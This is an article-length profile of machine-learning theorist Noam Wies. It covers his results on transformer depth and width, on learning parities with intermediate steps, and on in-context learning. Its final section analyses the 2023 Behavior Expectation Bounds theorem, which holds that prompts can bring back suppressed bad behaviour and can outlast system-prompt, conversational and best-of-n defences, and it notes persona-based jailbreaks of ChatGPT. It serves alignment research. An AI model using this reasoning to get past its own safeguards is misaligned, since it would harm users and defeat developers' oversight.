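# Noam Wies on the theoretical limits of aligning large language models

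## Noam Wies and his early results on what transformers can represent and learn

Noam Wies is a machine-learning theorist who did his doctoral research under Amnon Shashua at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In AI safety, he is best known for a 2023 theorem he proved with Yotam Wolf and others. It shows that, under certain assumptions, if a language model keeps even a small tendency towards some bad behaviour, a suitable prompt can bring that behaviour out. Before that, he studied what the networks behind language models can compute and what they can learn from examples.

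Shashua is best known as the founder of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Wies has spent much of his career at Shashua's companies. Globes' *Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI* describes Wies as a former algorithm specialist at OrCam, which makes wearable devices for people with impaired sight. He then founded AAI, now called doubleAI, with Shashua and several of Shashua's other former students. The Tel Aviv company builds AI systems for expert-level reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *doubleAI’s Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs*, names him as one of six co-founders in October 2026. Wies does not seem to have given talks or interviews about AI risk, so readers have to infer his views from papers he wrote with others. A theorem in a joint paper shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how worried any one author is.

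### Language models in outline

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible string of text. This assignment is called the language model distribution. The network works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. A prompt is text that a user or developer supplies for the model to continue. It selects the part of the distribution that covers continuations of that text, without changing the network's weights (the numbers set by training). A model is frozen if nobody alters its weights or internal activations while it is in use, which leaves the prompt as the only way to influence its output.

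Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The length of the vectors is the network's width, d, and the number of layers is its depth, L. Inside each layer, self-attention compares a "query" computed at one position with a "key" computed at every other, then adds up "values" from those positions, weighted by how well the query and keys match. A standard layer has about 12d² weights, so the stack has about 12Ld², and a designer with a fixed number of weights must trade depth against width.

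After the first, very large round of training, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of fine-tuning. Razin explains in *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment* that developers train a reward model on data about people's preferences and then use reinforcement learning to maximise that reward. Theorists often measure how far such training has moved a model with the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q, which is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only when the two are identical, and its value depends on their order. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.51, and if they are swapped it is about 0.37.

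### Depth pays only up to a threshold

In 2020 researchers generally thought that a transformer's shape hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that, beyond six layers, performance depended on the number of parameters and barely on how they were divided between depth and width. This was odd, since depth had been a decisive advantage in image networks for years. In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued that this happens because depth is so effective in self-attention that it quickly reaches the limit set by the width.

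Their measure is the separation rank. If the input positions are split into two halves, A and B, the network's output can be written as a sum of products in which one factor depends only on A and the other only on B. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. For example, a·b has rank 1, while a + b has rank 2 because it equals a·1 + 1·b. A function of rank 1 cannot model dependence between the two halves (if it is a probability density, they are statistically independent), and a higher rank means that the network can represent more intricate dependence.

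To make the problem tractable, Levine and colleagues stripped out the normalisation steps and the ReLU activations, leaving the bare connections of self-attention. Such a layer multiplies three things computed from its input, the query, the key and the value, so its output is a polynomial of degree 3, and stacking L layers brings the degree to about 3^L. With H for the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer), they proved:

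- if L < log₃ d, then log₃ of the separation rank lies between 3^(L−2)·(log₃(d − H) + a) and ½(3^L − 1)·log₃(d + H), where a = 2 − L − log₃ 2;
- if L > log₃ d, it lies between roughly ½·d·L and 2·d·L, leaving out lower-order terms.

Both statements hold for all settings of the weights except a set of measure zero, so a network with random weights satisfies them with probability 1.

A rough count of monomials shows where the threshold comes from. A polynomial of degree D in d variables has roughly d^D terms when the variables far outnumber the degree, and roughly D^d when the degree is far larger. Substituting 3^L for D turns the first expression into d^(3^L), which is double-exponential in depth and only polynomial in width, and the second into 3^(L·d), where depth and width count equally. The changeover comes at about 3^L = d. Since every monomial has separation rank 1, this kind of count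 gives the upper bound above the threshold, once a further argument has removed the dependence on the length of the text. For the lower bounds, Wies and his coauthors evaluated the network on a grid of inputs and arranged the results in a matrix whose rank cannot exceed the separation rank. The matrix entries are polynomials in the weights, so finding one choice of weights that gives the matrix a high rank proves that almost all choices give at least as high a rank.

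Below the threshold, a shallower network can reproduce a deeper one only if its width grows double-exponentially with the ratio of the depths. Above the threshold, a shallower network needs only polynomially more width to have the higher separation rank. The authors conjectured that it can also reproduce the deeper network exactly.

For the experiments, they restored everything they had removed and trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and 1 million to 600 million parameters. They compared 6 layers with 12, 12 with 24 and 24 with 48 at equal parameter counts. The deeper network had no advantage when both were small, but performed better once both were wide enough. The width d at the crossover grew exponentially with depth L, following ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555·L with an R² of 0.998.

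The theory predicts this form, but its constants are far from the fitted ones. The fitted line puts the crossover at a width of about 215 for 6 layers and 1,140 for 36, where 3^L would give 729 and more than 10^17. The theorems also don't predict the finding that very small deep networks did worse than shallow ones of the same size. The paper's practical advice therefore rests on the fit. The fit puts the best shape for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, at 80 layers instead of the actual 96, with somewhat more width, and the best trillion-parameter network at 95 layers and a width of about 30,000. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 20% in network size at depth 100, which covers error in the fitted constants but not the chance that the trend changes between 600 million parameters and a trillion.

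### A small vocabulary wastes width

Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021) proved in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* that widening a transformer beyond the rank of its embedding matrix does little for its separation rank. The transformer first looks up each token in this matrix, which holds one vector of length d, the network's width, for every entry in the vocabulary. The matrix's rank, r, is the number of independent directions these vectors span. If the vocabulary has 257 entries and the network is 1,000 wide, the vectors span at most 257 of the 1,000 dimensions. The logarithm of the separation rank is at most of order L·min(r, d), ignoring logarithmic factors.

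The proof reuses the monomial count. Because the embedding is linear, a polynomial in d variables whose inputs lie in an r-dimensional space can be rewritten as a polynomial of the same degree in r variables. A nearly matching lower bound, of order L·(min(r, d) − H), assumes more than log₃ d layers, fewer heads than r and, for token vocabularies, a text of unbounded length. No real system meets the last condition, though the authors conjecture that a moderate length is enough.

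Once r is smaller than d, extra layers still raise the bound but extra width does not. This bears on a 2020 finding by Henighan and colleagues that the best transformers for images and mathematics were about ten times deeper, relative to their width, than those for language. They attributed the difference to the kind of data. Wies and colleagues noticed that some of the deep image models used a vocabulary of only 256 pixel intensities, while a typical language model used 30,000 or so tokens. So they used English text throughout and shrank the vocabulary. With 2,000 tokens, 24-layer and 48-layer networks performed about equally well. With 500 tokens the deeper network overtook the shallower one, and with 257 it did so earlier.

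Short tokens are a confound, because a window of a fixed number of tokens then covers less text. To control for this, the authors went back to the 2,000-token vocabulary and restricted only the rank of the embedding, to 500. The deeper network took the lead when the shallower one reached a width of 504. The rank seems to be the only plausible explanation for a crossover at that width.

The bottleneck wastes parameters. A 12-layer network of width 680 and about 70 million parameters, with its embedding rank cut to 16, did only as well as an unrestricted network 25% smaller. ALBERT, a Google language model with a deliberately compressed embedding, has a similar ratio of rank to width, and the authors infer a similar waste there. They also found a second bottleneck in the middle of the network, where attention works in more dimensions than the width can pass on. In Google's T5-11B, attention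 used 16 times as many dimensions as the width. In tests at that ratio, an ordinary network needed only about 55% of the parameters to do as well. Applying that estimate to T5-11B is a large extrapolation, because the test networks had at most 70 million parameters and T5-11B has 11 billion, but a revised T5 had already removed the mismatch. Ordinary language models avoid the vocabulary bottleneck because their vocabularies are far larger than their width. It matters more for models that read raw bytes or proteins, such as one leading protein model that was 1,280 wide with a vocabulary of 33.

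### Hidden parities and the value of intermediate steps

Both of these results are about what a model could represent with some setting of its weights. Training may not find that setting, and parity is the classic case in which it does not. The learner receives many strings of d random bits, each labeled by whether a fixed, hidden subset of d/2 positions contains an odd or even number of 1s, and must learn to predict the label.

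This is hard because a guess that has every hidden position right except one matches the true label exactly half the time, no better than chance. Gradient descent, which improves a network by small corrections, therefore gets almost no signal about which corrections to make. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million possible subsets.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, showed that the difficulty goes away if the training data include the intermediate results. Suppose the string is 10110010 and the four hidden positions are the first, third, fourth and sixth. The bits there are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". A learner trained end to end gets only the eight bits and the answer. With intermediate supervision, it also gets the parity of the first pair (1 and 1, even) and of the second pair (1 and 0, odd), and the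 final answer is the parity of those two results. Each prediction then depends on just two earlier symbols. A 32-bit string has only 496 pairs, and the learner's predictions improve as soon as it finds the right one.

The theorem concerns a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, not a transformer. Stochastic gradient descent trains only its recurrent weights, and the others keep their random starting values. The network receives the correct earlier results during training but must use its own at test time. Each intermediate target must be the sign of a polynomial applied to a weighted sum of at most N earlier symbols. The resources needed for learning grow polynomially with the length of the sequence and exponentially with both N and the degree, so these two must stay constant as the problem grows. For parity, both are 2. If the network also has a large enough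 polynomial width, then with high probability its error, averaged over the training steps, falls below any chosen ε after a polynomial number of updates. Without the intermediate labels, N is d/2 and the guarantee no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and others had earlier shown that full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates in that case. Their lower bound does not cover stochastic gradient descent from specially constructed starting weights, which can learn parities.

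The same argument covers any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function has a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, in which every gate depends on a few earlier ones, and each gate's output can serve as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from inputs and answers alone. But whoever writes the labels must already have the circuit, so the network learns to carry out a known procedure rather than discover one.

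A test on transformers agreed with the theory. Wies and colleagues trained networks the size of BERT-base, a widely used Google language model, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. The networks learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate labels, but showed no sign of learning it without them after more than two million steps.

This gave a theoretical reason for chain-of-thought training, a practice then spreading in which a model learns from examples that write out the working before the answer. Nye and colleagues had used it to raise accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%. The theorem covers training on correct worked steps. It does not apply to the reinforcement learning now common for reasoning models when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the steps are then unlabelled. Learning parity took a number of labels proportional to d, and the authors left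 open whether a constant number would be enough.

### Work at doubleAI

Errors accumulate over long chains of steps, and the parity theorem handles this only by making every step very accurate. If each step fails 1% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling the error while the system works on a problem. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, the theory of how many examples guarantee a low error with high probability. The system proposes candidate steps, each with its own test, and keeps only those that pass on m random inputs. For a chain of at most k steps with |P| candidates at each, m = (2k/ε)·ln(|P|k/δ) inputs are enough to keep the overall error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidates, 100 steps, ε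 = 5% and δ = 1%, that is about 64,500 inputs. The guarantee assumes reliable tests and a reliable check that the steps, if correct, together solve the problem. The researchers concede that how to get either depends on the domain. The paper credits Wies with methodology, investigation and software, and others with the formal analysis.

He also co-authored *FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning. It contains 120 programming problems about graphs, such as adding up the weights of all sets of vertices that contain no four-cycle. Courcelle's theorem guarantees that each problem has an efficient algorithm on tree-like graphs, but finding it is difficult. The solution that the authors explain in full takes at least 15 interdependent reasoning steps. Software can check the answers and generate more problems of the same kind, so the authors also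 suggest using the method to create training tasks for reinforcement learning.

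## How a prompt tells a model which task to perform

A few worked examples in a prompt can make a language model much better at a task without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Wies and his coauthors argue that the model already learned many tasks in training, and the examples show which one the user wants. Their later theorem on bad behaviour uses the same mechanism, with behaviours in place of tasks.

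### Texts seen together and texts seen apart

The group first approached the subject by studying pretraining, the first round of training. Before pretraining, developers cut the corpus into chunks short enough for the network to process at once. In *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021) proved that a transformer can model much stronger dependence between two texts if they appeared in the same chunk than if they appeared in different ones.

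When two texts are in the same training chunk, self-attention connects them directly in every layer, and the dependence the network can model between them grows very fast with depth. A text in an earlier chunk can affect how the network processes a later one only by changing the weights, and the learning rate keeps each change small.

The proposed remedy, kNN-Pretraining, puts a sentence in the same chunk as the sentences elsewhere in the corpus that are closest to it in meaning (its "k nearest neighbours"). This improved sentence representations and answers to open-domain factual questions, with no new text or extra parameters. A variant, kNN-TAPT, applies the same idea in the extra round of training that adapts a model to a particular task.

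But almost no text in an ordinary training corpus resembles a prompt made of worked examples, and a result about what a network can represent doesn't explain why such a prompt works.

### A prompt as evidence about a hidden task

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) begins by adapting the "probably approximately correct" standard of learning to a model whose weights cannot change. The prompt contains k examples, each an input followed by its label and a newline, and then a new input. The model's prediction is the label to which it gives the highest probability of coming next. A family of tasks is in-context learnable if, for any ε and δ, enough pretraining text and enough examples bring the model's error rate to within ε of the best achievable rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same frozen model must meet this standard for every task in the family.

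They then modelled pretraining text as a mixture, meaning a weighted sum of simpler distributions called components. Each component is a task. To produce a piece of text, nature first picks a task according to fixed prior weights and then draws the text from that task's distribution. Nothing in the corpus says which task produced which text. The results rest on four assumptions:

- Pretraining works: with enough text, the model's next-token probabilities all come within any chosen error of the true ones.
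- Within each task, the texts on either side of a newline are nearly independent. The product of their separate probabilities, divided by their joint probability, lies between c₁ and 1/c₁.
- Within each task, every token has a probability above some floor c₂, whatever came before it.
- Every task has a prior weight of at least c₃.

The lower bound on token probabilities is there because a string of worked examples is unnatural text, and conditioning on it could be meaningless if it had probability zero under a task. The lower bound on task priors is there because no fixed number of examples could single out an arbitrarily rare task.

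What a prompt does to a mixture follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let wᵢ be the prior weight of task i and Pᵢ its distribution, so that the whole mixture gives a string s the probability Σᵢ wᵢ·Pᵢ(s). The probability of a continuation y after a prompt p is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of p alone:

P(y | p) = Σᵢ wᵢ·Pᵢ(p)·Pᵢ(y | p) / Σⱼ wⱼ·Pⱼ(p)

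This is again a mixture of the same tasks, now with the weights

wᵢ(p) = wᵢ·Pᵢ(p) / Σⱼ wⱼ·Pⱼ(p).

A task's weight after the prompt is its prior weight times the probability of the prompt under that task, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact for any mixture, whether or not the four assumptions hold.

Suppose a task has a prior weight of 0.001, and each example is 5 times more likely under it than under the rest of the mixture. Four examples multiply the task's odds by 625, which raises its weight from 0.1% to 0.625/(0.625 + 0.999), or about 38%. Six examples raise it to 94%. Because each example multiplies the odds, even a task with a prior of one in a million would need only four or five more examples to reach a similar weight.

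The near-independence assumption allows the evidence to multiply like this, but it applies only within each task. Across the mixture as a whole, the examples are strongly linked because they all come from the same hidden task, so earlier examples affect the prediction for the next one.

### The guarantee

Lemma 1 of the paper gives the speed at which wrong tasks fall behind. Suppose the examples come from task φ*, and let Δ be the smallest KL divergence between φ*'s distribution over single examples and any other task's. If Δ is greater than 8·ln(1/(c₁c₂)), then for any wrong task φ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

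P_φ(p) / P_φ*(p) < exp(−(k/2)·(Δ − 8·ln(1/(c₁c₂)))),

provided that k exceeds 16·T²·ln(1/δ)·ln²(1/c₂)/Δ², where T is the length of an example in tokens.

The logarithm of this ratio is roughly a sum with one term per example, and each term averages −Δ or lower. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent terms can deviate from its expected value, ensures that at least half of the expected advantage remains. The subtracted term accounts for the prompt's unnatural features, which are leftover dependence between examples, inserted newlines and possibly wrong labels.

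Theorem 2 builds on this result by adding the condition that, in every task, the best label is more probable than any other by at least 4·(1 − c₁²). The family is then efficiently in-context learnable, which in the preprint means that the required amounts of pretraining text and examples grow polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Once the right task dominates the weights, the model ranks the labels as that task would. Errors left over from pretraining can only make the model mix up labels that were nearly tied, and choosing wrongly between those reduces accuracy only slightly.

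The result still holds if the labels in the prompt are flipped at random. This matches an experiment by Min and colleagues, who found in 2022 that random labels in the examples barely hurt performance. In the mixture, most of the evidence about the task can come from the inputs. A film review followed by the wrong verdict is still recognisably part of a review-rating task. One wrong label can change an example's probability under any task by a factor of at most 1/c₂, which the allowance in Lemma 1 already covers.

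In 2022, Xie and colleagues had already described in-context learning as inference about a hidden concept. Their proof covered only mixtures of hidden Markov models (simple text generators that move between unobserved states), assumed perfect pretraining, and guaranteed success only as the number of examples went to infinity. Wies and his coauthors allowed any mixture that meets their assumptions, tolerated imperfect pretraining, and gave the first bounds for a finite number of examples. These bounds matter in practice because people use in-context learning when they have only a handful of examples.

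### What the assumptions cost

The constants are much less encouraging than the form of the result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so the floor c₂ can be at most 1/50,000. Even if the examples are perfectly independent, Lemma 1 requires tasks to differ by more than 8·ln(50,000), or about 86.6 nats per example. For examples of 20 tokens, each token must therefore be on average about 76 times more likely under the right task than under any other. For examples of 500 tokens, the factor is only about 1.2. A real model gives many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000, which raises the requirement further.

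The number of examples is also large. For 20-token examples from tasks that differ by 100 nats, the lemma's formula gives about 225 for 95% confidence, while real prompts often contain four or eight.

Theorem 2 also needs the factor of 8 in its condition on Δ, because its proof relies on Lemma 1. The theorem as stated omits the factor, which would reduce the required 86.6 nats to 10.8. Wies and colleagues left this mismatch in the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That version also tightened the definition of "efficient" to polynomial in the logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ. The pretraining assumption gives only polynomial growth in 1/ε and 1/δ, so the proof supports the preprint's definition but not the published one. Restoring the factor of 8 fixes the first slip, and neither slip affects the mechanism.

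A gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the condition on the labels can hold only if 4·(1 − c₁²) is at most 1, which means c₁ must be at least 0.87. The joint probability of every pair of strings must therefore be within about 15% of what full independence would give. Ordinary paragraphs are far from meeting this requirement, because if one mentions an unusual surname, the next is many times more likely to mention it too.

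The theorem also cannot cover a mixture containing two tasks with the same inputs but different labels, such as labeling film reviews by sentiment and labeling the same reviews by genre. In this model a label is a single token, so the two tasks can differ by at most ln(1/c₂) nats, which is too little under either version of the condition. According to a footnote in the published version, the theory predicts sensitivity to labels when they are the main thing separating two tasks. The reweighting rule does predict this, but the guarantee doesn't extend to such cases.

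These are worst-case conditions, and in-context learning works in many situations that violate them. The theorem is best read as a proof that recognising a task can be efficient, not as a way to calculate how many examples a real prompt needs.

### Whether real models update this way

The reweighting rule is exact for a mixture, but whether a trained language model behaves like a mixture of stable tasks has to be tested empirically. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence that must hold if the order of the data carries no information. If a model has seen 50 coin flips and then generates more flips of its own, the generated flips contain no new information, so on average they should not change its prediction. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

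They tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models generated 25 further coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 further flips, more models drifted outside that range. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a made-up medical task written in words. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

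That conclusion is too strong as an objection to Wies's account, which requires only approximate independence and does not cover long runs of self-generated data. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of going wrong at each step becomes large over a long run, and that their datasets were small and synthetic. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 follow-up, describes a procedure that stabilises the predictions enough to restore the property.

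Other work examines errors in these updates. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect of example order to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. The models' predictions were still closer to Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicting biased coin flips updated broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and that most of their error came from poor starting beliefs.

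Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found a more systematic departure from Bayesian updating, in which the weight of older evidence shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If that factor were 0.8, an endless run of examples would carry only as much weight as five new ones, which would limit what a long prompt can do. However, their tests used quantities that changed over time, and some discounting of older evidence is sensible in that case.

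Several recent studies examine the beliefs that models express about explicit hypotheses. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models are more consistent with Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity but did not reliably turn this into better predictions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer directly, whereas modern reasoning models can calculate the correct answer exactly in simpler cases and, if they can run code, approximate it closely in harder ones. Such step-by-step calculations are weak evidence about the reweighting rule, which describes how a prompt shifts next-token probabilities without deliberate calculation.

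The closest test of the mixture picture comes from small transformers trained on mixtures that researchers built. In one experiment in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), each task is an urn with its own proportions of different balls, and the model sees draws from one urn and predicts the next. When training included few urns, the transformer came to behave like a predictor that reweights exactly those urns, in line with Wies's rule. When training included many, it behaved as if any proportions were possible, so it could handle urns it had never seen. With intermediate numbers of urns, it often started with the broader strategy and later switched to the narrower one. Both strategies are Bayesian, but only the narrower one involves recognizing a task from training. A weighted average of the two predictors, with three fitted constants,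 closely matched the transformers' outputs (a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns).

Wies and his coauthors acknowledge this gap. They cite a 2023 finding by Jerry Wei and others that models can learn tasks in context that were absent from pretraining, and they leave open the question of how to extend their theory to such tasks. Results in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) suggest that models both recognize tasks and learn from the examples, in proportions that depend on the task. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 42% with no examples, 69% with one random example and 76% with four. Most of the gain came from the first example, which showed the model what form the answer should take. When the task was to turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 37% with one example chosen for its similarity to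 the question and 63% with four, but only 13% with four random examples from the same task. If examples only identified the task, any four should have worked about equally well, so here the model seems to have learned from what the examples contained.

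## The theorem that a suppressed behaviour can be prompted back

If examples in a prompt can show a model which task to perform, bad text in a prompt might also bring out a bad behaviour. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, using a framework they called Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB). The first version appeared in April 2023, and Wolf and colleagues (2024) published a revised one at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

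### Scoring behaviour

BEB assumes that every sentence has a true score on a given behaviour, from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). The scores on different behaviours can diverge. If someone calls you an idiot and then rightly tells you to see a doctor, that scores well on helpfulness and badly on politeness. The behaviour expectation after a prompt s is the average score of the model's next sentence y:

B_P(s) = Σ_y P(y | s)·B(y)

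Alignment training tries to raise this number, and an attacker looks for a prompt that lowers it.

The framework then splits the language model distribution into an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

P = α·P_bad + (1 − α)·P_good

The split applies to whole texts, so each component is a way of writing an entire text. The motivation comes from the training data. In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of sources such as GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia, each with its own distribution, and then sort the sources into two groups. The theorem needs three conditions:

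- The weight α of the ill-behaved component before any prompt is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the behaviour expectation of P_bad is at most γ, a negative number.
- P_bad is β-distinguishable from P_good. This means that if P_bad has written n sentences, the KL divergence between the two components' distributions over the next sentence is on average greater than β, for every n from zero upwards.

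The April 2023 version required the last condition to hold after every possible prompt. The revision requires it to hold only on average over texts sampled from P_bad, which is much easier to satisfy.

Theorem 1 states that, under these conditions and for any ε > 0, there is a prompt of

(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's behaviour expectation below γ + ε. The model then behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved component, or worse.

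Making a behaviour rarer gives little protection, because the prompt length depends on the logarithm of α. With β = 5 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 4 sentences if α is one in a million and 7 if it is one in a trillion, so an attacker would need only three more sentences if training made the ill-behaved component a million times rarer.

### The proof

Let the ill-behaved component write a text s of n sentences. The logarithm of P_bad(s)/P_good(s) is a sum with one term per sentence, and the expected value of each term is a KL divergence greater than β. The expected total is therefore more than βn. At least one text must reach the average, so there is a text s for which

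P_good(s) / P_bad(s) < e^(−βn).

Use this text as the prompt. By the reweighting rule for mixtures, the odds of the well-behaved component against the ill-behaved one become

((1 − α)/α)·P_good(s)/P_bad(s) < e^(−βn)/α.

Let w be the weight of the well-behaved component after the prompt, which is always smaller than these odds. The model's behaviour expectation is (1 − w) times that of P_bad plus w times that of P_good. Since all scores lie between −1 and +1, this differs from the expectation of P_bad by at most 2w. The expectation of P_bad is at most γ by assumption, so

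B_P(s) < γ + 2·e^(−βn)/α.

At the length given in the theorem, the last term equals ε/2. The proof would also work with ln 2 in place of ln 4.

The change is abrupt. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence contributes 5 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about 148. Its weight is about 0.015% after one sentence and 2.2% after two, so someone who tested only two-sentence prompts would conclude that the model was safe. The weight then rises to 77% after three sentences and 99.8% after four.

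Wies's earlier theorem on in-context learning assumed nearly independent examples and a minimum probability for every token. Theorem 1 needs neither assumption, largely because it only has to show that one suitable prompt exists. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues also show that suitable prompts are common among texts sampled from P_bad, provided that the variance of the log ratio grows by less than a constant σ² per sentence. With the values they later estimated for Llama 2 (β = 20 and σ² = 50), a random ten-sentence text from P_bad would work with 95% probability if α were one in a million.

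The April version includes a similar theorem for mixtures of many personas. A rare persona can be easier to bring out than a more common bad tendency if it is distinctive enough. If the smaller terms are left out, a persona with a weight of one in a trillion and β = 20 needs about 1.4 sentences, while a component with a weight of one in a million and β = 5 needs about 2.8. Wolf and colleagues suggested that this was why users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards by asking it to play a character.

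### System prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Theorems 2 to 4 cover three common defences, each of which lengthens the prompt the attacker needs.

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's input, often to encourage good behaviour. In the mixture it counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, which the attacker has to outweigh. According to Theorem 2, a system prompt of m sentences adds at most

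(β′/β)·m + (σ/β)·√(m/δ) + 1

sentences, with probability 1 − δ over system prompts drawn from P_good. Here β′ is an upper bound on how much each well-behaved sentence separates the components on average. With the Llama 2 estimates (β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35) and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence system prompt adds about 20 sentences. This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first. The components must remain distinguishable after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and every bad sentence must be more probable under P_bad than under P_good, whatever came before.

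In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the prompt, so a refusal makes further refusals more likely. Theorem 3 therefore requires the user to write enough to outweigh all of the model's replies, at a rate of β′/β sentences for each sentence of reply, plus a square-root term and one extra sentence per turn. Once the user has written enough, the model's replies start to make further bad behaviour more likely. The April version also showed that a model pushed into bad behaviour continues it until the later conversation is about as long as the prompt that caused it.

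Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and releasing the one that scores highest. Theorem 4 adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the required prompt to overcome this, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers at β = 5. The proof treats the best of n answers from P_bad like a single answer from P_bad, which is correct only if P_bad never gives a good answer. Suppose it gives one a quarter of the time, so that γ = −0.5. The best of ten answers is then bad only about 6% of the time, however long the prompt. The theorem as stated is false for such components, and best-of-n sampling with an accurate scorer is a better defence than the theorem implies.

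### How much the premises assume

The theorem's substantive assumption is that the ill-behaved part of the model's distribution stays bad after every prompt. Splitting the distribution is always possible, and one of the two parts will always score at least as badly as the whole.

A model could open a new text with an insult 20% of the time but never write one after any preceding text. No prompt could bring out the insult, because any prompt would prevent it. This is consistent with Theorem 1, since no component of the model stays bad once there is a prompt. But it contradicts the April 2023 abstract, in which Wolf and colleagues claimed the result for any behaviour with a finite probability. They added the qualification "within the limits of this framework" in the published abstract. Their slides still conclude that a long enough prompt can always misalign a frozen model, which the theorem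 doesn't prove.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that ignores its prompt. Suppose every sentence has a 1% chance of being bad, whatever came before it. A component of weight α that always behaved badly would make the model write an unbroken run of bad sentences with probability at least α, however long the run. But the probability of ten in a row is 10^−20, and it falls towards zero as the run gets longer, so no such component exists. More generally, the premises imply that a model left to write forever without a prompt has some fixed chance of behaving badly on average over the long run. That is a strong claim about any real model, especially one trained to recover from bad text.

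A model might also switch character partway through a text. If its bad character has a 10% chance of switching to the good one before each sentence, long bad runs again become vanishingly rare, and the theorem doesn't apply. But the model isn't much safer, because a prompt that makes the bad character almost certain still leaves about a 90% chance that the next sentence is bad, for a behaviour expectation of −0.8. The proof requires only that the ill-behaved component be bad after the one prompt it constructs, not after every prompt.

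Distinguishability is easier to relax. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that the divergence per sentence can shrink towards zero as the text gets longer, as long as the total grows without limit. If the divergence per sentence shrinks as one over the square root of the length, for example, the prompt has to grow with the square of ln(1/α) instead of ln(1/α). The guarantee fails if the total has a ceiling. A component with a weight of one in a million and at most 10 nats of evidence in its favour could never rise above a weight of about 2%.

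Wolf and colleagues defend treating a language model as a mixture of text-generating processes, in which a prompt favours the process most likely to have produced it. They argue that this captures how strongly real models depend on context. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama models for 100 behaviours, and these separated good statements from bad ones with about 95% accuracy on average. This shows that the models represent the difference, but a model could use the same information to recognise bad text and refuse to continue it. The appendix also uses this separation to derive an approximate split of the next-token distribution, but the theorem needs a split of whole texts into persistent components.

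The paper lists two more limitations. First, the theorem concerns only the next sentence, so a model that begins badly and then corrects itself counts as misaligned. Second, the proof draws its prompt from P_bad, which nobody can extract from a real model.

### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues could not access the true components, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta had already aligned with RLHF, on statements showing a bad behaviour. They used the fine-tuned model as P_bad and the original chat model as P_good. For agreeableness, one of the two behaviours they tested, the divergence between the models stayed above about 20 nats per sentence, which gives the estimate β = 20. For hostility to immigration, it was roughly half that.

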